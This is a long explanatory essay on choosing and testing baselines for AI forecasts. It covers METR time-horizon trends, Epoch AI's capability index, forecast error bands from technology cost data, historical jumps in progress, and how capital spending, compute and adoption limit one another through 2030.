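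They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but the finding complicates the choice of window. On METR's tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in 2024 and its o3 about 2 hours in 2025, so a window that opens in 2024 contains almost the whole climb through the easy stretch and little from before it. That may account for some of the speed in the 88.6-day figure. Within the range of METR's tasks, the refitted curve also gives no support to the idea that longer tasks get progressively easier to add, though it doesn't show what happens at 2,000 hours.

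### Epoch AI's break of April 2024

The best-documented change of slope comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On its arbitrary scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and about 15.5 points a year afterwards, an acceleration that it rounds to 90 percent.

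To find the break, Epoch AI took 149 AI models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record when they appeared. It tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitting two straight lines that met at each date, and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both still favoured the break, by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. When Epoch AI redrew the data at random 2,000 times, one criterion favoured two lines about 90 percent of the time and the other about 80 percent.

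This is fairly good evidence that the index did not rise at a constant rate, but weaker evidence about when or how the rate changed. The 90 percent interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI also notes that it compared the break only with a single straight line and did not test a smooth acceleration. Epoch AI had acknowledged in earlier work on combining benchmarks that "real accelerations might be more continuous".

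Epoch AI returned to the question in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves to the earlier part of each series and compared their predictions for the later part. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date. Three of four measures showed acceleration, including ECI and METR's horizons. On those three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another to all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times faster. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

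The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives AI models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that the other three accelerated because they concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. It adds that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a break.

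Suppose an author in early 2026 wants to extend ECI by three years. The old slope adds 25 points and the new one 46. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon, so the 21-point difference is about four doublings, or a nearly twentyfold difference in task length. By the same rule, the doubling time is about 7 months on the old slope and about 4 on the new one, close to METR's figures for its long and medium windows.

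The new slope is the better choice for a projection of two or three years. It is recent, reasoning models are a plausible cause of it, and a return to the old slope would mean that developers had somehow lost what they had gained. But an author who uses the new slope also assumes that the change in 2024 was a single event. If it was part of a gradual acceleration, the baseline should include further acceleration, and a scenario with steady growth of 15 points a year would depart from that baseline and need a reason.

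METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main estimate that Anthropic's scores on its own version of ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look like a speed-up.

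The result also depends on which AI models count. Anthropic had previously reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), concedes that the public models alone can support a case for one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders cannot easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An author should therefore use the same set of models, public or internal, to draw the baseline and to identify departures from it.

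### Goodman's problem

No amount of data removes this kind of choice. The philosopher Nelson Goodman explained why in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far is green, so people expect the next one to be green. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue. If past cases gave equal support to every pattern they fit, they would support the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue as strongly as the prediction that they will be green.

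Goodman pointed out that whether "grue" or "green" needs a date in its definition depends on the language one starts from, so mentioning a date is not enough to rule "grue" out. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date, green after) would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. Goodman's own answer was that people may project the predicates that have become "entrenched" through a long history of successful use, which "green" has and "grue" lacks.

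Extrapolating a trend requires deciding what counts as continuing in the same way. The forecast "time horizons double every 131 days until 2028 and every 40 days after that" is very like "grue", and readers are right to ask why the rate changes in 2028. However, a 2022 forecast that ECI would rise 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards would have looked just as arbitrary, and it would have been about right. A rule that excludes unexplained dates is therefore useful for drawing baselines, but it will exclude some true predictions.

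The choice of scale is harder, because every option looks natural. Steady increments on ECI correspond roughly to steady percentage growth in METR's horizons. Under Nguyen and Fithian's measure of difficulty, that relation is curved, so the same progress can look straight on one scale and curved on the other. Entrenchment favours constant growth for quantities such as computing power, which engineers and economists have projected that way for decades. It offers much less help with time horizons, which nobody measured before 2025. An author who claims that a curve will continue needs some explanation of what produces it.

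### Constant or accelerating economic growth

Economists have had the same argument about world output, using data that cover a much longer period. World output has grown by roughly 3 percent a year in recent decades. At that rate, it would be about ten times its 2020 size by the end of the century. But over the past twelve thousand years, growth was mostly far slower, and it sped up as the economy grew.

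David Roodman fitted that longer history in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Without its random element, his model has the form

$\frac{dY}{dt} = sY^{1+B}$

where $Y$ is world output. If $B$ is zero, this is constant growth. If $B$ is above zero, each doubling of output raises the growth rate, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. It is the same curve as the superexponential one above, with $q = 1/B$. Roodman estimated a positive $B$, and his median date for infinity was 2047. He didn't believe that output could become infinite. He read the result as a sign that the economy is less stable over the long run than the last century suggests.

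The economist Michael Kremer set out a mechanism behind the curve in 1993. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and the larger population has still more ideas. In the twentieth century, however, richer families began to have fewer children, which cut the link between output and population. That would explain why world growth has not accelerated since about 1970. Roodman noticed that recent output had fallen short of his model's predictions.

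Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford, replied in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that estimates of output and population before modern times are largely guesswork, and that the case for smooth acceleration relies heavily on them. He thought the history was at least as consistent with a few abrupt transitions, above all the Industrial Revolution. Robin Hanson had fitted a similar pattern in 2000, with separate exponential phases for hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. On that view the growth rate stays constant until the next transition, and the curve can't be used to predict reliably when that will come.

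All three readings fit much of the same history but yield very different baselines for 2100. The last fifty years are evidence against simply continuing Roodman's curve, since growth did not rise as the curve implied. They are weaker evidence against its mechanism. If AI systems could do research, output could again lead to more researchers without waiting for more births, and the loop that Kremer described might resume. An author can build a scenario on that possibility, but should then present it as a claim about AI and research, with its own evidence. It is not enough to say that growth has always accelerated, because it has not done so for two generations.

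### What to fix before writing

Most of the freedom in choosing a trend is harmless if the author fixes the measure, years and curve early and in public. For a time horizon, the author should state the success rate, the version of the task suite and whether unreleased models count. The choice of years needs a reason, such as the arrival of reasoning models, that doesn't depend on how the scenario ends. The curve should appear as a formula with its parameters. With enough data, the author can choose among curves as Epoch AI did, by holding out the latest values and seeing which curve predicts them best. If the measure later changes, the author should recalculate the whole series on the new version before deciding that the trend has broken.

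The author should then show the same projection under rival baselines. For the example above, the baseline might be METR's 50 percent horizon (version 1.1, published in January 2026) for public models since 2023, growing at a constant rate with a doubling time of 130.8 days from 16 hours in March 2026. This baseline reaches a work year in September 2028, and the other growth curves in the table put that date between November 2027 and December 2029. If a scenario has an AI model doing a year's work in the middle of 2027, it is ahead of all the curves, and its author has to explain why. If the date is early 2028, the author has to defend the choice of baseline first, because a critic using the data since 2023 would count a departure from the trend and one using the data since 2024 would not.

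## How far off extrapolated trends usually are

A projection can miss even when its author has picked the right curve, because growth varies from year to year. If AI time horizons often stray a doubling from their trend within a year, a scenario that is one doubling ahead after a year should not count as a departure. Authors therefore need to know how large the error usually is before they count departures. The best evidence comes from older technologies, for which researchers can make thousands of forecasts from old data and compare them with what happened next.

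### How the error grows with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen and dropped the other 13, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies would fail to improve, so real forecasts would probably have been somewhat less accurate than their results suggest.

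They treated each cost as a random walk with drift. If $y$ is the logarithm of the cost, then each year

$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$

The drift $\mu$ is the trend, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $\sigma$. Shocks in this model are permanent. After an unusually good year, the next year's progress starts from the better level, and the series has no tendency to return to its old line. Someone who fits a straight line through all the data instead treats every deviation from that line as temporary.

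To make a forecast, one averages the last $m$ yearly changes to estimate the drift, and extends the series at that rate from its latest value. Over the next $t$ years, two errors build up. New shocks accumulate, which contributes a variance of $\sigma^2 t$. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, and the forecaster repeats that mistake every year, so after $t$ years it contributes $\sigma^2 t^2/m$. Together,

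$\text{error variance} = \sigma^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$

Suppose the author has seven yearly measurements, which give six changes, so $m = 6$. The bracket is $1 + 1/6$ one year ahead and $4 + 16/6$ four years ahead. Taking square roots gives typical errors of $1.08\sigma$ and $2.58\sigma$. By the fourth year, about 40 percent of the variance comes from the error in the estimated trend.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date as if the later data were unknown. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the six most recent yearly costs ($m = 5$). The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, so a realistic band is about 1.4 times as wide. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to shocks that carry over, so that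 a good year tends to be followed by another. They chose the strength of this carry-over to fit the errors, which makes the match less impressive, although one value worked for all 20 forecast lengths.

Forecasts improved as $m$ rose from 4 to 16, so an AI trend based on two or three years of data needs a much wider band than one based on fifteen. Faster progress was also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, $\sigma$ was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both measured in natural logarithms.

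### The size of a departure

The formula makes it possible to measure how far a scenario has left its trend. The size of a departure is its distance from the trend, divided by the typical error at that date:

$S = \frac{y_{\text{scenario}} - y_{\text{trend}}}{\sigma\sqrt{t + t^2/m}}$

If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within a size of 1, and about 95 percent within a size of 2. An author who estimates $\sigma$ from only six changes should widen the 95 percent band to a size of about 2.6, because the estimate may be too small.

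For AI time horizons, $\sigma$ is hard to estimate because METR's series is short and its early values come from a handful of models. One option is to borrow the relation that Farmer and Lafond found between $\sigma$ and the rate of improvement. METR's original trend was a doubling about every 207 days, or seven months. That is a yearly rate of 1.22 in natural logarithms, so $\sigma$ would be about 0.95, or 1.37 doublings a year. No technology in Farmer and Lafond's data improved that fast, so applying their relation here is itself an extrapolation. The table gives the resulting band for a trend based on six years of data.

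| Years ahead | Band in multiples of σ | Band in doublings, up or down | Equivalent lead or lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.5 | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2.2 | 15 months |
| 3 | 2.12 | 2.9 | 20 months |
| 4 | 2.58 | 3.5 | 24 months |

On these figures, a milestone projected to be four years away could easily arrive two years early or late, even if the underlying trend does not change.

### The record of technology forecasts

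Using a different forecasting rule does not help much. The main alternative to a steady trend over time is Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Farmer and Lafond cite a 2013 comparison by Nagy and colleagues that found the two about equally accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared them again and found that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between two extrapolations of the same technology is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

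Expert judgement can also be wrong. According to Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

Kahn and Wiener also listed 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the year 2000. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reviews the list using a 2002 assessment by Richard Albright. Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?") and counted those with an average of 2 or better as accurate, which about 45 percent were. The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and business computers, and their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

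Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He notes that they gave odds as high as five to one, or 83 percent, for a separate list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, so the main list should have been likelier still. But many of the forecasts were vague, and nobody asked other experts in 1967 for a comparison.

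Their projections of quantities were more accurate. The world had about 6.1 billion people in 2000, so the surprise-free figure of 6.4 billion was about 5 percent too high, and the naive figure of 7.2 billion about 18 percent. Population is an easy case because it changes slowly. Still, extending a measured series is easier than guessing which inventions will arrive, and a scenario about AI usually has to do both.

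### How often trends jump

Farmer and Lafond's band covers ordinary variation, including the trend breaks in their own data, but a scenario may assume a sudden leap. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for historical examples of such leaps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Its researchers measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate, minus the years that had actually passed. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a new record of 800 is 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They counted jumps of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large".

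A study of 38 trends found 88 jumps of more than 10 years' progress, 39 of them large. The 88 jumps came from 63 separate events. Many occurred in series so irregular that they had no clear trend to break. The researchers judged only ten events to be both large and clearly outside the earlier trend, among them the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

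The researchers deliberately chose cases that looked likely to contain a jump, so these numbers do not give the chance of one in an ordinary trend. Discover magazine reported that AI Impacts offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump. Even in this sample, 18 of the 38 trends had no jump of more than 10 years. One of the 18 was the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current wave of AI, did not produce such a jump in its contest's error rates either, though the researchers had only two earlier years for comparison.

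The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to extrapolate the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend based on British warships. But those warships had grown superexponentially, along something closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. No one built a larger ship for about forty years, so the hyperbola did not predict what came next.

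Grace also shows that a jump in one series can come from steady growth in another. Aeroplanes got faster year by year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop until 1919, when they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Someone tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes could have foreseen the jump in crossing times. An author can defend a leap in an AI scenario by naming the series that has been growing steadily and the threshold it is about to cross.

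### Testing AI trends on later models

METR published its first trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) and warned that growth might have sped up in 2024. It now estimates a time horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Extending the trend from there, at 207 days per doubling, gives a best horizon of about 190 minutes in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR put Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, 3.8 times as long, or 1.9 doublings above the trend.

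With the borrowed value of $\sigma$, this departure has a size of about 1.3. A trend that had not changed would exceed its projection by that much roughly one time in ten. The miss is therefore evidence of faster growth, but not overwhelming.

Some of the miss may come from METR's change of tasks in January 2026, which raised the estimates for several recent models. METR measured two models on both suites. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, was about half a doubling above the trend on the old tasks and a full doubling above it on the new ones. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was about one doubling above the trend on either suite. Opus 4.6 has no estimate on the old tasks, but if the new suite inflated its horizon by 55 percent, as it did for GPT-5, the model would still have been about 1.4 doublings above the trend.

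Measurement error is also large. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and the trend's projection of 150 minutes falls just below it. On the old tasks, the interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes and contains the projection of 140, so a critic with only the old data could not have said whether Opus 4.5 had left the trend.

In a broader test, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026, *The Customer Is the Builder*) fitted a straight line to the logarithms of METR's horizons for leading models released before February 2025, and compared it with the eight leading models that followed. All eight were above the line, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. These results are closer to one or two independent misses than to eight, because shocks in a random walk are permanent, so one early surprise would lift every later model. The test also used METR's revised estimates,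 which nobody had in February 2025.

The fit to past data gave no sign of this. METR's 2025 line accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, which METR took as strong evidence of exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) objects that METR had offered no quantitative evidence to rule out other curves. METR maintains that it compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits and found the exponential much better. But a close fit is easy to get when a series grows from a few seconds to an hour. Over roughly ten doublings, a line can account for 98 percent of the variation and still typically miss by nearly half a doubling. The next year may also bring a change that the past data don't reflect.

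Published error bands can be too narrow for the same reason. Malo and colleagues projected that AI models would reach a time horizon of one work month (167 hours) around September 2027, with a band from April 2027 to February 2028. They computed the band by randomly resampling the models, so it leaves out error from the tasks and from the choice of years. Their slower trend, which uses data from 2019 on, gives November 2028, nine months after the band ends.

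Epoch AI's capabilities index has been steadier. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and at 15.5 points a year the top score should have reached 158.9 by early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released that month, scored 158.55. The match is close, but Epoch AI estimated the slope from data up to December 2025, so only the last three months were a real forecast.

Experts have not clearly done better than extrapolated trends. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey of AI specialists that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

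The miss was less severe than it looks because, as a reader pointed out in a comment, the set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent meant five correct answers. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, which made three different problems between them. But the institute had found in a September 2025 paper that specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. An author who puts the baseline below the trend because experts expect a slowdown should take this record into account.

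These misses were all underestimates, while Kahn and Wiener's list was far too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts were also slightly optimistic, though the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. So the record gives no general reason to raise every AI baseline.

### How many years ahead a baseline works

How much a scenario stands out from the trend depends on whether it contains a single leap or a lasting change of speed. On METR's original trend, with the band in the table, a leap of three doublings in the first year has a size of 2.0 after a year, so it stands out. If growth then returns to its old rate, the same leap has a size of only 0.8 after four years, because the band has widened.

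A lasting change takes longer to show. If the speed of growth doubles, the size of the departure is 1.2 after one year, 1.6 after two and 2.0 after four. It never goes much above 3, however long the scenario lasts, because the author has only six years of data to estimate the old speed from. A complete halt gives the same sizes in the other direction. So four years ahead, any outcome between a halt and doubled speed is a departure of size 2 or less.

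A steadier series allows finer distinctions. Epoch AI's record score rose by about 2.9, 2.5, 5.1 and 3.5 points in the four quarters to March 2026, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 2.3 points a year. That is a sixth of the yearly growth, whereas Farmer and Lafond's relation would suggest about three-quarters. With the observed gains and $\sigma$, a return to the slope from before April 2024 would reach a size of 2 in six to eight months. This estimate is probably optimistic, because four quarters are very little data and include no break like the one in 2024.

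For AI trends that are less steady and have only a few years of data, then, an author can use a baseline to tell a large departure from ordinary error for a year or two. Beyond that, the author can still compare a scenario with the trend, but only extreme departures will stand out.

A scenario in which an AI model does a year's work in the middle of 2027 is by then about 3.3 doublings ahead of the baseline that doubles every 130.8 days. With Farmer and Lafond's relation and three years of data, the band at that date is 2.9 doublings, so the departure is only about 1.1 times the band, even though all the growth curves give later dates. If time horizons were as steady as Epoch AI's index has recently been, the departure would be about 5 times the band. Whether this scenario departs from the trend therefore depends mostly on $\sigma$, which METR's series is still too short to determine.

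## Fitting compute, capability and adoption trends together

AI trends depend heavily on one another, and an error band around a single series does not capture this. Companies buy chips, buildings and electricity to get compute. More compute and better algorithms produce more capable models, which attract users, and the revenue from those users pays for more chips. If one series in this loop slows, the others will probably slow as well. A baseline that extends each trend separately may therefore describe a future that cannot happen, even if each trend looks safe by itself.

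### Spending against the size of the economy

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own many of the world's largest data centres. Their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) was about $410 billion in 2025. After the first quarter of 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). In late October, Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, still put the plans at $720 billion to $740 billion, and found that third-quarter spending was 84 percent higher than a year earlier.

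The table continues the 77 percent growth to 2030 and compares the result with US gross domestic product (GDP), which is nearly the same measure as the GNP that Kahn and Wiener projected. The GDP figures start from roughly $31 trillion in 2025 and grow at an assumed 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2 percent |
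| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4 percent |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 6 percent |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 11 percent |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 18 percent |

All private investment in the United States, including houses, factories and oil wells, has recently totaled about 18 percent of GDP. For the trend to hold, four companies alone would have to spend the equivalent of that share by 2030. Some of their spending goes abroad, and the 2030 total would be about 5 percent of world output. But three more years of growth at the same rate would bring their annual spending to $39 trillion.

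The companies would probably run short of money well before then. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, gives a combined free cash flow for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and minus $45.2 billion a year later. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. The four companies' capital expenditure totaled $207 billion in that later quarter, so their operations must have brought in about $180 billion, or $720 billion a year at that rate.

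Bank of America estimates that the big data-centre companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, leaving a shortfall of $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That implies about $1 trillion of cash from operations. If the four companies alone brought in that much and kept their spending on trend, they would have to raise about $280 billion. This looks possible, since they and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Alphabet and Meta plan to raise a combined $180 billion more. In 2028, spending on trend would reach $2.3 trillion. Even if cash from operations grew another 40 percent, the four companies would have to raise almost $900 billion that year.

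Spending growth will therefore probably slow in 2028, and the current trend seems unlikely to last through 2029. Investors have started to worry about the cost. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies lost about $900 billion of market value after announcing their third-quarter results, but also that Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. New spenders could also keep the total growing for longer. SpaceX, for example, plans to increase its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027.

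Spending could level off at more than $1 trillion a year rather than crash, but that would still affect the rest of the baseline, including GDP. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI-related investment contributed about 1 percentage point of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40 percent of the total. A scenario in which spending stops growing should therefore also include slower economic growth.

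### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind paid for, extends several trends together. The compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. If that continues, training the largest models of 2030 will take about $10^{29}$ arithmetic operations, a thousand times as many as the leading models of 2025 took. The chips and equipment for such a run would cost about $200 billion and draw about 10 gigawatts of power, an amount only the largest power plants can generate. AI companies' revenue had been roughly tripling each year, and at that rate would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

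Epoch AI looked for reasons this might stop. Developers could run out of public human-written text before 2027, but they can also train on images, video and AI-generated data. Electricity is unlikely to be a limit before 2028, because companies can build solar farms with batteries or their own gas plants, and can spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the study, also considers whether developers might shift compute from training models to running them. Epoch AI thinks the two will grow together, since a better model does more with the same computing budget. Epoch AI found investment the hardest to predict, because it depends on companies continuing to believe that the next model will pay for itself.

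To predict capability, Epoch AI fitted S-shaped curves to the best benchmark scores. On those curves, AI models would solve SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, in 2026, and RE-Bench, a set of research programming tasks of about eight hours, in 2027. They could solve FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, as early as 2027. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared that tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

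The study's forecasts for use were much more cautious. It forecast that AI assistants would make researchers at least 10 to 20 percent more productive at desk work, but that AI would contribute little to the drugs regulators approve by 2030, because those drugs were already in development. Its scenario for 2030 therefore combines a thousandfold increase in training compute with hospitals much like today's.

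Epoch AI extended most of its inputs separately, and they fit together only with some effort. Training compute grows with the money a developer spends on hardware, the computing power each dollar buys, and how long and how fully the developer uses the hardware:

$g_{\text{compute}} = g_{\text{money}} \times g_{\text{power per dollar}} \times g_{\text{use}}$

Each $g$ is a yearly growth factor. In the study, the cost of the largest clusters (groups of chips that work together) has grown 1.9-fold a year, and computing power per dollar 1.3-fold. Together these give 2.5-fold growth a year in the clusters' computing power, or about 90-fold in five years. For training compute to grow a thousandfold in that time, use of the clusters would have to increase elevenfold. Part of that could come from longer runs. Frontier runs last around two months, and Epoch AI has estimated elsewhere that developers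 have economic reasons not to go beyond about nine months, so runs could become about 4.5 times as long. The rest would have to come from keeping the chips busier or using more than one cluster.

The projection to 2030 can hold only if developers use up one-time slack. Once that slack is gone, spending on clusters would have to rise about threefold a year to keep training compute growing fourfold a year.

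Developers' spending may already be growing faster than the study's trend. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, compares the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, and finds that computing power grew about 3.55-fold a year. With computing power per dollar improving 1.3-fold a year, cost must have grown about 2.7-fold a year. At that pace, the largest cluster of 2030 would cost about $1.2 trillion, nearly as much as the four companies would spend on everything in 2027. A scenario author who assumes the companies' spending levels off in 2028 would almost certainly need to slow the growth in cluster cost too.

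### What a compute slowdown would do to capability

Two of Epoch AI's staff, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, argued in a 2025 essay published there that compute growth will slow soon. They expect investors facing uncertain returns to prefer building in stages, checking whether each generation of models earns money before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to build, which slows the cycle further.

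The leading AI companies can postpone a slowdown for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. According to November 2026 entries in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic's compute spending grew fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If global capacity kept growing at that rate and the three companies started with a quarter of it, they would be using all of it in a little over three years at fourfold growth, or almost ten years at threefold growth. Epoch AI notes that once their share is large, their growth will depend on how fast global compute production grows.

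Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what that would mean for METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the quality of the algorithms $A$. Algorithms improve as researchers run experiments, which use compute too:

$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$

Here $E$ is the compute that goes into experiments, $\lambda$ is how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When $E$ grows steadily, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. A developer that doubles its compute more slowly therefore also improves its algorithms more slowly. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute $R$, then

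$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\frac{d\log R}{dt}$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent. Whitfill and colleagues infer that $\gamma$ is constant from the fact that horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. On that assumption, if compute grows half as fast, so do horizons.

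They tested this on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not in training method. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in horizons within the groups they compared. The curve levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers did not consider the evidence decisive.

They then used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows around 2028. On that forecast, AI models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent success, the delay would be seven years. If the levelling-off is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

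A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the growth towards them happens after it begins. If the baseline has 130.8-day doublings and its growth rate halves at the start of 2028, the one-work-year horizon moves from September 2028 to about April 2029, and the ten-work-year horizon from November 2029 to about September 2031.

There are good reasons to doubt that horizons follow compute so closely. The model assumes that progress on algorithms is limited only by compute, not by the number of researchers. Accounting for staff growth changes little, since horizons still grow about 45 percent more slowly if hiring continues while compute growth halves. But AI systems that do research would be an enormous addition to staff, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that limited compute might not stop them from speeding up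 progress. METR's horizons have also lengthened faster since 2024, while Epoch AI's 2025 study described the growth of training compute as roughly steady. Reasoning models seem to have lengthened horizons without a matching jump in compute, and another advance might do the same.

### Counting users and revenue

Adoption has a less tidy record than compute. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025 it asked about using AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent of firms said they had. It then asked about using AI in any business function, and about 18 percent said they had. Over the next eight months that share rose to 22 percent, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

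Joining the two questions into one series would imply that use had more than doubled in under a year and that every American firm would be using AI by about early 2028. The new question alone supports a much slower baseline. If adoption keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, 48 percent of firms will use AI at the end of 2030. A logistic curve gives about 60 percent, and constant percentage growth gives 83 percent. These figures don't measure how much each firm uses AI, because a bakery that drafts one advertisement with it counts the same as a bank that automates its back office.

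The number of individual users has a ceiling too. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. Three more doublings at that rate would bring the total to 6.4 billion in October 2027, about the number of people who use the internet.

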